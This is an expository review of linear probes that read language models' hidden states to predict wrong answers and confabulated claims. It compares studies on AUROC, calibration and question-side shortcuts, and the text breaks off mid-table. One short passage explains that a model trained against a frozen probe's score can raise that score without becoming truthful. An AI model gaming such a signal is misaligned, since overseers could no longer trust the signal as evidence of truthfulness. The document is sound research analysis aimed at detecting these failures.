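# Linear probes as readings of a language model's self-knowledge and confabulation, and as training signals

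## What a linear probe is and what it would have to show

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a neural network's internal numbers. Researchers have probed networks that process language for about a decade, at first mostly to look for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Much of the recent work uses probes to try to tell whether a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is about to get an answer right or is making one up. These models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so the text alone gives little warning, and a classifier that picked up a difference inside the model would be useful. Some researchers have also used the probe's score to choose what a model learns from. Both uses depend on the score measuring what the probe's name suggests, but a probe can predict errors very well without measuring that.

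### Hidden states and the probe formula

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, drawing partly on the tokens before it, and adds that update to the token's vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The running sum is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a formula for the hidden state at layer ℓ that comes down to

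h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and u_k is whatever layer k added.

A linear probe takes one such hidden state, h, and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2.2 becomes about 0.9. Training finds the w and b that make the labels on a set of examples as probable as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. In a model like Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 numbers.

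Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler version in *No Answer Needed*. They average the hidden states from questions the model got right, average those from questions it got wrong, and use the difference between the two averages as w. They leave out the sigmoid, but this doesn't change the order of the scores because the sigmoid always rises with its input. They got a robust probe from as few as 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

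One reason to use a linear probe is that each layer also takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map, so the probe picks up roughly what a later layer could. Another is that a weak classifier is less able to compute the answer itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews evidence that more flexible probes can reach high accuracy by memorising surface patterns in their training data. Neither reason shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Information stays in the residual stream until some layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so a probe may well be picking up information that later layers don't use.

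### Where the labels come from, and where the probe looks

To train a correctness probe, a researcher asks the model a question, stores a hidden state, lets the model answer, and grades the answer against a reference, labeling it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do this with one answer per question, with random sampling switched off. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" in the training set, which teaches the classifier to predict the fraction of answers that are right.

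That fraction is only a stand-in for knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100, which will be right about 75% of the time if it picks numbers at random. The labels also include the grader's mistakes. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes datasets that list only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any other correct answer is marked wrong and the probe learns to predict it as an error.

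Other researchers label statements as true or false instead of labeling the model's performance. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) builds true sentences from tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by swapping in a value from another row. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with a correct answer and an incorrect one, taken from the model's own output when possible. A probe trained this way learns to distinguish true claims from false ones, including claims the model would never have made, which is a different task from predicting how well the model will perform.

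The position of the hidden state matters about as much as the label. At the last token of the question, the probe can only make a prediction about an answer that doesn't exist yet. Seo and colleagues prefer this position for studying self-awareness, because once the answer is in the text, spotting an error may only take reading comprehension. At the end of the answer, the probe can assess a specific claim. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also uses the first token after the answer. Finding the errors within a long text requires a score at every token, which a probe can also produce, but a score in mid-sentence may be an extrapolation. For example, Kadavath and colleagues trained their classifier only on the last token, though it produced a score at every token.

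### What a good score could reflect

Suppose a probe separates right answers from wrong ones well. At least four different quantities could be behind its success.

A probe might track the question's difficulty. Most models get obscure questions wrong, so a probe that has learned which topics and formats tend to produce wrong answers can score well without any access to what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that their classifier could be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

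A probe might track recall, meaning whether the model is retrieving a stored association or completing the sentence without one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with three sentences. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The same model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, which leads it to produce a true sentence about where Obama studied and a false one about where he was born. A probe that tracks recall would separate the Johnston sentence from the two about Obama, but it would not flag the false one.

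It might track truth. Such a signal would be low for a false claim however familiar its parts are, and whoever wrote it.

A probe might instead track the model's own estimate of its reliability, an internal quantity that rises when the model is likely to be right. This estimate can be high when the answer is false, since a model may be confident in a misconception. It can also change while the facts stored in the model's weights stay the same. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, which gave the model a better chance of answering, the figure rose to 78%.

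The claim that Obama was born in Chicago shows how these quantities can differ. The question is easy and the recalled association is strong, so the first two would give a high score. A truth signal would be low because the claim is false. We can't tell what the model's own estimate would be without examining the model, because that estimate depends on whether anything inside the model marks this association as one it tends to get wrong.

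Self-knowledge is information a model holds about whether it knows something, as distinct from how hard the question is for any model. A probe that detects only difficulty therefore doesn't detect self-knowledge. Recall is a borderline case, because whether retrieval succeeded is a useful fact about this model but not a judgement on the answer. Whether the answer is true is a fact about the world, even when the model proposed it, and only the model's own estimate of whether it is true is self-knowledge in the full sense. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard called privileged knowledge, the part of self-knowledge that nobody could recover from another model's hidden states on the same question.

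Confabulation is a fluent false claim that a model produces as if it knew it, and many papers call it hallucination. Definitions vary, and the differences affect the results. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently if asked again. Its example is a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The definition excludes misconceptions that the model learned in training and repeats every time. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) applies the word to cases where the model's output is confidently wrong while a probe is unsure. This is a reasonable way to sort disagreements between probe and output, but it can't be used to test the probe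 because the probe is part of the definition.

The same probe can score very differently depending on whether confabulation is defined narrowly or broadly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that its probe was much better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words, but failed to detect wrong answers that the models gave consistently. Those answers are confabulations in the broad sense but not in Farquhar's narrow sense.

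### Ranking and calibration

"Works well" is ambiguous in another way. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and a probe gives every right answer a score of 0.9 and every wrong answer a score of 0.8.

AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures miscalibration by grouping answers by score and averaging the gap between each group's average score and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower values are better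 for both expected calibration error and the Brier score.

For comparison, take a second probe that gives every answer 0.7.

| Measure | 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | Always 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, all in the right order: 1.0 | 2,100 ties, each worth half: 0.5 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.7 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| Brier score | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.007 + 0.192 = 0.199 | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21 |

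The varying probe sorts the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. The constant probe is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same score and so can't tell them apart. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell answers apart, and here it is nearly the same for the two probes.

The constant probe's failure is more serious, because nothing can repair it. The varying probe would make no mistakes if the cut were moved from 0.5 to 0.85, and anyone could work that out from a handful of graded answers. Azaria and Mitchell ran into a milder form of the varying probe's problem. Their classifier for the last layer had an AUROC of 0.76 on sentences that the language model had written itself, but with a cut at 0.5 it labelled only 62% of them correctly, because it called too many of them true. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut, about 0.87,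 and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

A model's own outputs can also have a badly placed threshold. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined the margin between "yes" and "no" when a model judges whether an answer is valid. The margin ranked answers well without a probe, but it was off by a constant. Correcting that constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 85% to 94% in one with 8 billion. Some knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe may therefore be available from the model's outputs once the threshold is corrected.

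The choice of measure matters when a probe is used to filter training data. With the varying probe, keeping the 70 highest-scoring answers would remove all 30 wrong ones, but dropping every answer that scores below 0.5 would remove nothing. A paper that reports only AUROC therefore doesn't show how a fixed cut-off would behave, and this needs checking again whenever the data change. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that its probe's ranking carried over to the mathematics test MATH-500 but its probability scale did not.

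### Early work

Belinkov traces probing to two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, moved to self-knowledge in 2022. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 with good calibration on trivia questions it had not seen, but calibration was often poor on other kinds of task. A year later Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to predict whether statements were true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, and at the best layer its accuracy averaged 71% with one language model and 83% with another.

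Neither of these was a linear probe on a fixed model. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the language model along with the new output, so their result shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than its hidden states contained before retraining.

### From measuring a model to training it

Researchers have since used probes in training. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* runs a probe over a model's reasoning, replaces the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tunes a model on the result so that it learns to state the probe's score itself. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses linear probes in fine-tuning to reduce toxic language.

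A probe's score can also be used in training as a loss mask or a reward. A loss mask is a set of zeros and ones that marks which tokens count towards the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses such masks, with a classifier choosing the tokens; the masked tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Turning a probe's scores into a mask requires someone to pick a cut-off. A reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output and then adjusts the model to increase, and a probe's score can be used as one directly.

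Such a score should pass three tests before anyone treats it as a reading of self-knowledge. It has to beat baselines given only the question, since otherwise the question's difficulty could explain it. It has to hold up on new data, because a classifier can score very well on one dataset by learning its quirks. It should also correspond to something the model uses, which high probe accuracy can't establish. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes use among its conditions for calling an internal representation a belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across domains.

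A probe used as a training signal must pass a harder test, because its score must stay accurate once the model is trained on it. It may not, since the score rises with w·h. Any change that pushes the model's hidden states in the direction of w will raise the score, whether or not the model's claims have become truer. A frozen probe, whose weights stay fixed while the model changes, can't distinguish the two cases.

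## How well probes predict wrong answers and invented claims

Researchers usually test a probe by training it on one set of graded answers and measuring how well it ranks the answers in another. The result means more if the probe also beats a simpler method, such as asking the model how confident it is or using the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The main AUROCs reported below range from about 0.73 to 0.99. Much of that spread probably comes from what each team chose to predict and which examples it left out, so a higher figure may just reflect an easier task.

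### Before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of their questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of short-answer trivia questions. They used 10,000 of these to choose the best layer for each model, split the rest into five parts, and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. They avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

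They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with classifiers trained on the same right-or-wrong labels but without the model's hidden states. The classifiers' only input was an embedding of the question, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. On TriviaQA, one of these classifiers, a logistic regression, slightly outperformed the probe.

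The embedding contains nothing about the model under test, so on questions like those it was trained on, the probe may have learned only which kinds of question tend to go wrong. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe, though, because a difference between two averages is about the simplest linear probe. Logistic regression tunes every weight to fit the labels, so a logistic regression on the hidden states might have beaten the embedding. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues put more weight on other factual datasets, where the probe outperformed the embeddings.

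Some of the models answered "I don't know" without being told to, and these answers correlated strongly with the probe's score. Part of that correlation may come from the probe's training labels, which presumably counted "I don't know" as wrong because it doesn't match the reference answer.

This probe is linear, and the team evaluated it only by AUROC. Its output is a position along a line, not a probability, so its calibration can't be measured until someone fits a conversion to probabilities.

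Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, also read the last token before the answer, but looked at single facts. Models often know some facts about a person or film but not others. This was true of Google's Gemma 2 2B for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in the data. The facts came from Wikidata and concerned football players, films, cities and songs. Each prompt gave a name and a relation, such as a film's title and "director", and stopped just before the answer.

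One study classified facts by where the tokens of the correct answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have produced next, rather than by grading the model's answers. A fact counts as "known" if more of those tokens rank in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if the reverse is true. For Gemma 2 2B, this gave 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten facts. A linear probe separated the two groups in the test set with an AUROC of 0.90, and did equally well on the 9-billion-parameter version.

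These labels make the task easier than predicting errors. A correct token in 400th place counts as known, although the model would almost never produce it. Facts whose tokens all rank in the middle are excluded. The AUROC of 0.90 therefore measures how well the probe separates facts ranked near the top of the model's list from facts ranked near the bottom.

Accuracy is also a poor guide here. The probe for Pythia 70M, one of the smaller models, was right 82% of the time, but so was the random baseline, because one label was far more common than the other. The probe's AUROC was 0.55, close to guessing. The probe for Gemma 2 2B was also right 82% of the time, but its labels were balanced and the baseline was 51%. Tamoyan and colleagues also report the test loss, which rises when the probabilities are off but also depends on how well the probe separates the groups.

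### Forecasts and calibration

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests calibration more directly. The models answered questions about news events, such as where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing. Most prompts included several news articles. The model had to reason, give an answer and state the probability that the answer was right. It was told in the prompt that the Brier score would determine its reward.

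Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained for forecasting. It was right about 37% of the time and stated an average confidence of about 50%. The team also tested two general-purpose GLM models. For each of these, they trained probes on 11,835 answers, three for each of 3,945 questions. They used another 1,930 answers to choose the layer and type of probe, and tested on 2,960. They applied the probes to the prompt and the model's reasoning, cut off before the final answer.

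| Model | Probe | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Covariance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Only the mean probe is linear. It averages the hidden states of all the tokens and takes a weighted sum of the result. The attention probe weights tokens differently depending on their hidden states, and the covariance probe multiplies pairs of values before adding them up. This nonlinearity may not matter much for calibration, since the best-calibrated probe for GLM-4.5-Air was linear, with an error of 0.097.

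The probes had clearly lower calibration errors than the stated confidence, but the comparison favours them because each probe learned from thousands of graded outcomes, while the stated confidence was not corrected using such outcomes. When Eternis-Forecaster stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with those graded answers could replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. Since the probe ranked this model's answers no better than the stated confidence did, such a correction might remove most of the probe's advantage in calibration. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues corrected the stated confidence of a model trained to report it well. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe on new contest problems.

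Both GLM probes ranked answers better than the models' stated probabilities did. Better ranking is harder to dismiss, because relabeling the stated probabilities can't improve their order. The team ran three checks on the result.

- They trained probes on shuffled labels, with right and wrong assigned at random. These scored near chance, so the procedure doesn't produce good scores from nothing.
- They tested whether the length of the reasoning could account for the result, since a model may reason for longer when a question is hard. It didn't explain the signal in GLM-4.5-Air.
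- They removed answers where the reasoning had already given away what the probe wasn't meant to see: a drafted answer for GLM-4.7-Flash, a stated probability for GLM-4.5-Air. On the 1,747 answers left for GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. Only 423 were left for GLM-4.7-Flash, and its lead of 0.055 could have been chance.

None of these checks accounts for the articles in the prompt. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore predict correctness fairly well by detecting whether the articles seem to settle the question. Probes that read only to the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. It is useful for a forecaster to know that the articles probably contain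 the answer, but this is information about the prompt rather than about the model itself.

Another experiment suggests that the score at least moves with the model's forecast. The team removed real articles one at a time, or inserted a false one, and compared the change in an attention probe's score with the change in the stated probability. The score and the probability moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. Removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than five points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would from random sampling. The probe's score still moved in the same direction as the probability in 79% of the 107. We'd expect this if the probe tracked the model's own estimate, but also if it tracked only how answerable the question is, since removing an article changes that too.

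### After the answer

The headline AUROC of 0.986 in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* does not measure how well probes predict wrong answers. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. That state can't reflect the request to check the answer, because a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens.

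The probe predicted Gemma's verdict on its own answer with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a regression that used the answer's token probabilities, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. But the verdict is a weak test for errors, because Gemma approved 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its right ones. Even a perfect prediction of the verdict would therefore miss about two thirds of the mistakes. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the model's margin between "yes" and "no", but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

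This makes the probe a good candidate for measuring the model's own estimate of its reliability. It also shows that the estimate can be far from the truth.

To check whether the wording alone could explain the result, the researchers trained a classifier on 202 surface features covering the word statistics and length of the question and answer. It predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.564, so the probe was clearly using much more information than vocabulary and length. But these features are very simple and wouldn't capture everything a reader could learn from the question.

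The same control casts more doubt on another of their findings. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's stated confidence, token probabilities and verdict together did no better than chance. But the surface features predicted whether second answers were right with an AUROC of 0.585. If that figure refers to the same 856 cases, most of the probe's advantage over chance was available from the text.

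The probe did much better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one written by GPT-4o. The model's original answer had often been right, and it only had to give that answer again. Predicting the second answer is then close to predicting whether the model knows the answer.

The paper also argues that the verdict signal reflects more than the question's difficulty. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question, used the share that were right as a measure of what the model knows, and trained a second probe to predict that share. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.007. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular probes can still give correlated scores if the entries of the hidden state are correlated. A more informative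 test was a regression that used the share of right samples, the stated confidence, the verdict and the token probabilities. Adding the probe's score to it slightly raised the AUROC for second-answer correctness, from 0.915 to 0.934.

The study reports calibration only for the model's outputs, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.20 for token probabilities. The probe's results measure ranking.

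### Invented names and dates in long answers

A long answer can contain both a true date and an invented name, so a single score for the whole text isn't much use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead score each entity (person, organisation, place, date or citation) separately.

To get labels, they prompted models for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. An entity has to be right in its context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counts as an error. Every token in an entity gets that entity's label.

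The labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The labels are also biased in a way that more data wouldn't fix, because the team treats "not enough information" as hallucinated. A true detail that is hard to find online therefore counts as invented in both training and testing, so a probe could gain some of its score by detecting obscurity.

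Two kinds of probe were trained. The linear probe reads each token's hidden state about 95% of the way up the layers. The LoRA probe adds low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers below and trained together with the probe. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only part of an entity may be wrong, for example the last two digits in "born in 2002". Training starts by penalising the probe's error on every token and gradually shifts to penalising only the error in each entity's highest score. Tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens, which would otherwise outweigh them.

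The main rival was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H = − Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, this is the share of the samples that fall in the group. If all ten samples agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it's 2.3. A high value suggests that the model has no settled answer, which is the arbitrariness in Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation.

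LongFact is a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

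The abstract compares the LoRA probe's score of 0.90 on the 70B model with semantic entropy's 0.71. A LoRA probe changes the model it reads, so its score may reflect information that the original hidden states didn't contain in that form. A linear probe on the unmodified model scores 0.87, still far above semantic entropy.

Semantic entropy may also be at a disadvantage in long text, which can often continue in several true ways. To score an entity, the team cut the answer off just before it and sampled ten continuations. Ten continuations of "She also worked with" could name ten real colleagues, giving a high entropy with no errors. Trivia questions usually have one right answer, and on them the gap for the 8B model almost disappears. The entropy of the next-token probabilities, which needs no extra samples, even beats the linear probe there.

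The trivia results have their own selection effect, because the team kept only questions that the model got right on all five attempts or wrong on all five. This gives clean labels but removes every question that the model gets right only some of the time.

AUROC can make a detector sound more useful than it is. When the linear probe on the 70B model is set to flag 10% of supported entities, it catches 65% of hallucinated ones. In a set of answers with 900 supported entities and 100 hallucinated ones, it would flag 90 supported entities and 65 hallucinated ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues say this isn't reliable enough for deployment. When they used their LoRA probes to make models abstain from doubtful answers, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Both of their measures, AUROC and the share of hallucinated entities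 caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, depend only on how the probe ranks entities, not on whether its scores are calibrated.

### Claims taken out of their text

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, score whole claims. The model writes one long answer, and GPT-4o-mini splits it into short statements that each make sense alone, such as "George Washington was the first president of the United States." The team then feeds each statement back into a model and probes the hidden state at its last token. The labels come from automatic checks against Wikipedia or web search results.

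The main advantage of the probes is that the model doesn't have to answer the question again. They did better than semantic entropy and about as well as methods that compare several sampled answers, with up to 100 times less computation. The team also fitted boosted decision trees, which can capture non-linear patterns, but these were only marginally better than the linear probe.

Each claim is given to the probe as new text, so the probe doesn't measure the state the model was in when it wrote the claim. It works more like a fact-check of someone else's sentence. Consistent with this, the cross-validated AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.80 at the last token of the claim and 0.55 at the first, where the model has processed almost none of it.

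The AUROC rose with the size of the model, from 0.726 at 3 billion parameters to 0.736 at 8 billion, 0.745 at 70 billion and 0.758 at 405 billion. The probes were trained on other topics and tested on biographies. Han and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the model's size adds a similar amount to the AUROC. The rise is probably real, but it's small for a 135-fold increase in size, and the margins of error of neighbouring sizes overlap.

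The training data and test claims also differed between models. The probe for the smallest model was trained on 1,531 claims and the probe for the largest on 4,469. Each model was tested on its own writing, and about 34% of the 3B model's claims were true, compared with 71% for the 70B model. Larger models may represent truth more clearly, as the team suggests, but more training data and different claims could produce the same trend.

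The paper calls most of the probes well calibrated, based on a plot in which the remaining claims get more accurate as the team discards more of the low-scoring ones. The plot shows that the probes tend to score correct claims higher than incorrect ones, but calibration means that the scores match how often claims are correct. A probe whose scores ranged only from 0.1 to 0.2 could produce the same curve.

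### Confident errors from misleading context

In all of these studies, the probe might be detecting little more than the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Errors that a model makes with little uncertainty are a useful test of this. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) deliberately produced such errors. They gave three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters questions from the standard datasets HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The models saw each question alone, with a correct passage, or with a passage that ChatGPT-4.1-mini had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods.

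The team sampled 15 answers in each condition. The share of right answers moved towards 1 with correct passages and towards 0 with false ones. On some questions, a model was right more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with the false one, and the measured uncertainty stayed low. For example, Qwen2.5-7B names Joe Biden when asked who the US president is. Given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it starts to write "Oliver", with a score of 45 for that first token, compared with 31 for "Joe" without the passage.

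How confident these errors are depends on the measure. For each token, Zhou and colleagues take the K highest logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and compute

uncertainty = K / Σ (logit + 1).

Adding the same amount to every logit lowers this uncertainty score but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the score doesn't measure how the model divides probability between options. The comparison also averages only the least uncertain tokens in each answer, so a low value shows that the model was sure of parts of a wrong answer, not necessarily the whole. The "Oliver" example is convincing on any measure, because the runner-up token's logit was 32, 13 below the top token's, which gives the top token nearly all of the probability.

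Semantic entropy would probably miss many of these errors. If the model repeats the planted falsehood in all 15 samples, the samples agree and the entropy is 0.

Zhou and colleagues use the uncertainty scores to select tokens, then train a probe on the combined hidden states of those tokens to predict whether the answer is right. The probe outperformed the uncertainty scores and worked best with the most uncertain tokens. Because the choice of tokens depends on the model's output, the procedure isn't a linear reading of one hidden state, even if the final classifier is linear. Zhou and colleagues document miscalibration in the model's output scores, and claim that the probe is better at finding unreliable answers.

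### What held-out prediction can establish

These experiments show that hidden states contain information about errors, across many models and several kinds of text. Without that information, no probe would beat 0.5 on new examples except by luck. Where the probe is linear, the experiments also show that a weighted sum is enough to extract the information.

They don't show what the information is. Suppose half of a test set is about geography, where the model gets 90% of questions right, and half is about sport, where it gets 30% right. A probe that detects only the topic, and outputs 0.9 for geography and 0.3 for sport, has an AUROC of 0.81 and is perfectly calibrated. It would beat every probe in the forecasting table on both measures and pass the shuffled-label test. It would also keep working on new questions as long as the mix of topics and the model's success rates stayed the same.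 Yet it would give every sport question the same score, including those the model reliably gets right.

Successful prediction also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, probes could predict the verdict from tokens after the line break too. But when the researchers disrupted the model's error detection, restoring the original hidden states at those tokens did not repair it.

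## Whether the probe reads the model or the question

A probe can predict a model's errors by detecting hard questions, without measuring anything specific to that model. To find out how much of a probe's score comes from the question, researchers compare the probe with a predictor that gets the same question but has no access to the model. The result depends heavily on which predictor they choose.

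### Three shortcuts

Seo and colleagues divide the information in a hidden state into two parts. Question-side information is available to any competent reader of the question. Model-side information is about the particular model, such as whether it has stored the relevant fact. They examined several question sets and found three main ways a probe can do well using only question-side information.

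An incomplete answer key can make a probe read the question rather than the model. The key for ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A probe trained on ParaRel can learn that "field of work" questions are usually labeled as errors. Repairing the key would then lower the probe's score, even though the model hadn't changed.

A probe may also rely on the question's domain. Llama 3 8B gets nearly everything right in some ParaRel domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so a probe that detects only the domain can predict well whether the model will answer correctly. But a model that is weak at history may still answer many questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, and this probe would predict failure on all of them.

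The type of question matters for a similar reason. On Mintaka, a set of questions written by crowdworkers, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions, 55% of those asking for a name or other entity, and 40% of those asking for a number. Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a probe can raise its score by detecting the question's format.

Seo and colleagues list several more, such as questions whose answer changes over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"). They doubt anyone could find and remove them all by hand, so they estimate their combined effect.

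### Subtracting what the question gives away

Their method is called the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. It has three steps.

1. Train a classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether its answers will be right, and measure the AUROC.
2. Replace the hidden states with embeddings of the same questions from sBERT, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector summarising its meaning. Train another classifier of the same design to predict the same labels. Its AUROC is the AQE.
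3. Subtract:

model-side contribution ≈ AUROC(hidden states) − AUROC(sBERT embeddings)

sBERT can encode a question's topic and format, but with only 22.7 million parameters it stores few facts. Which facts it stores should have little to do with which facts Llama stores, so the sBERT classifier has to rely on the question.

The AQE for Llama 3 8B was between 0.67 and 0.70 on five of the six question sets and 0.83 on the sixth, ParaRel. The classifier on Llama's own hidden states reached 0.89 on ParaRel, so about 84% of its improvement over chance could be achieved without looking at Llama.

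The team then weakened the shortcuts. On ParaRel, they tested the classifiers on domains absent from the training data. On Mintaka, they removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions, and then separated the domains too. They also separated the domains in their own dataset, Explain, which asks the model to explain a person, place or work.

| Question set | Hidden states | sBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
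| ParaRel, original | 0.8876 | 0.8261 | 0.0615 |
| ParaRel, domains separated | 0.7034 | 0.5755 | 0.1279 |
| Mintaka, types removed | 0.7570 | 0.6406 | 0.1164 |
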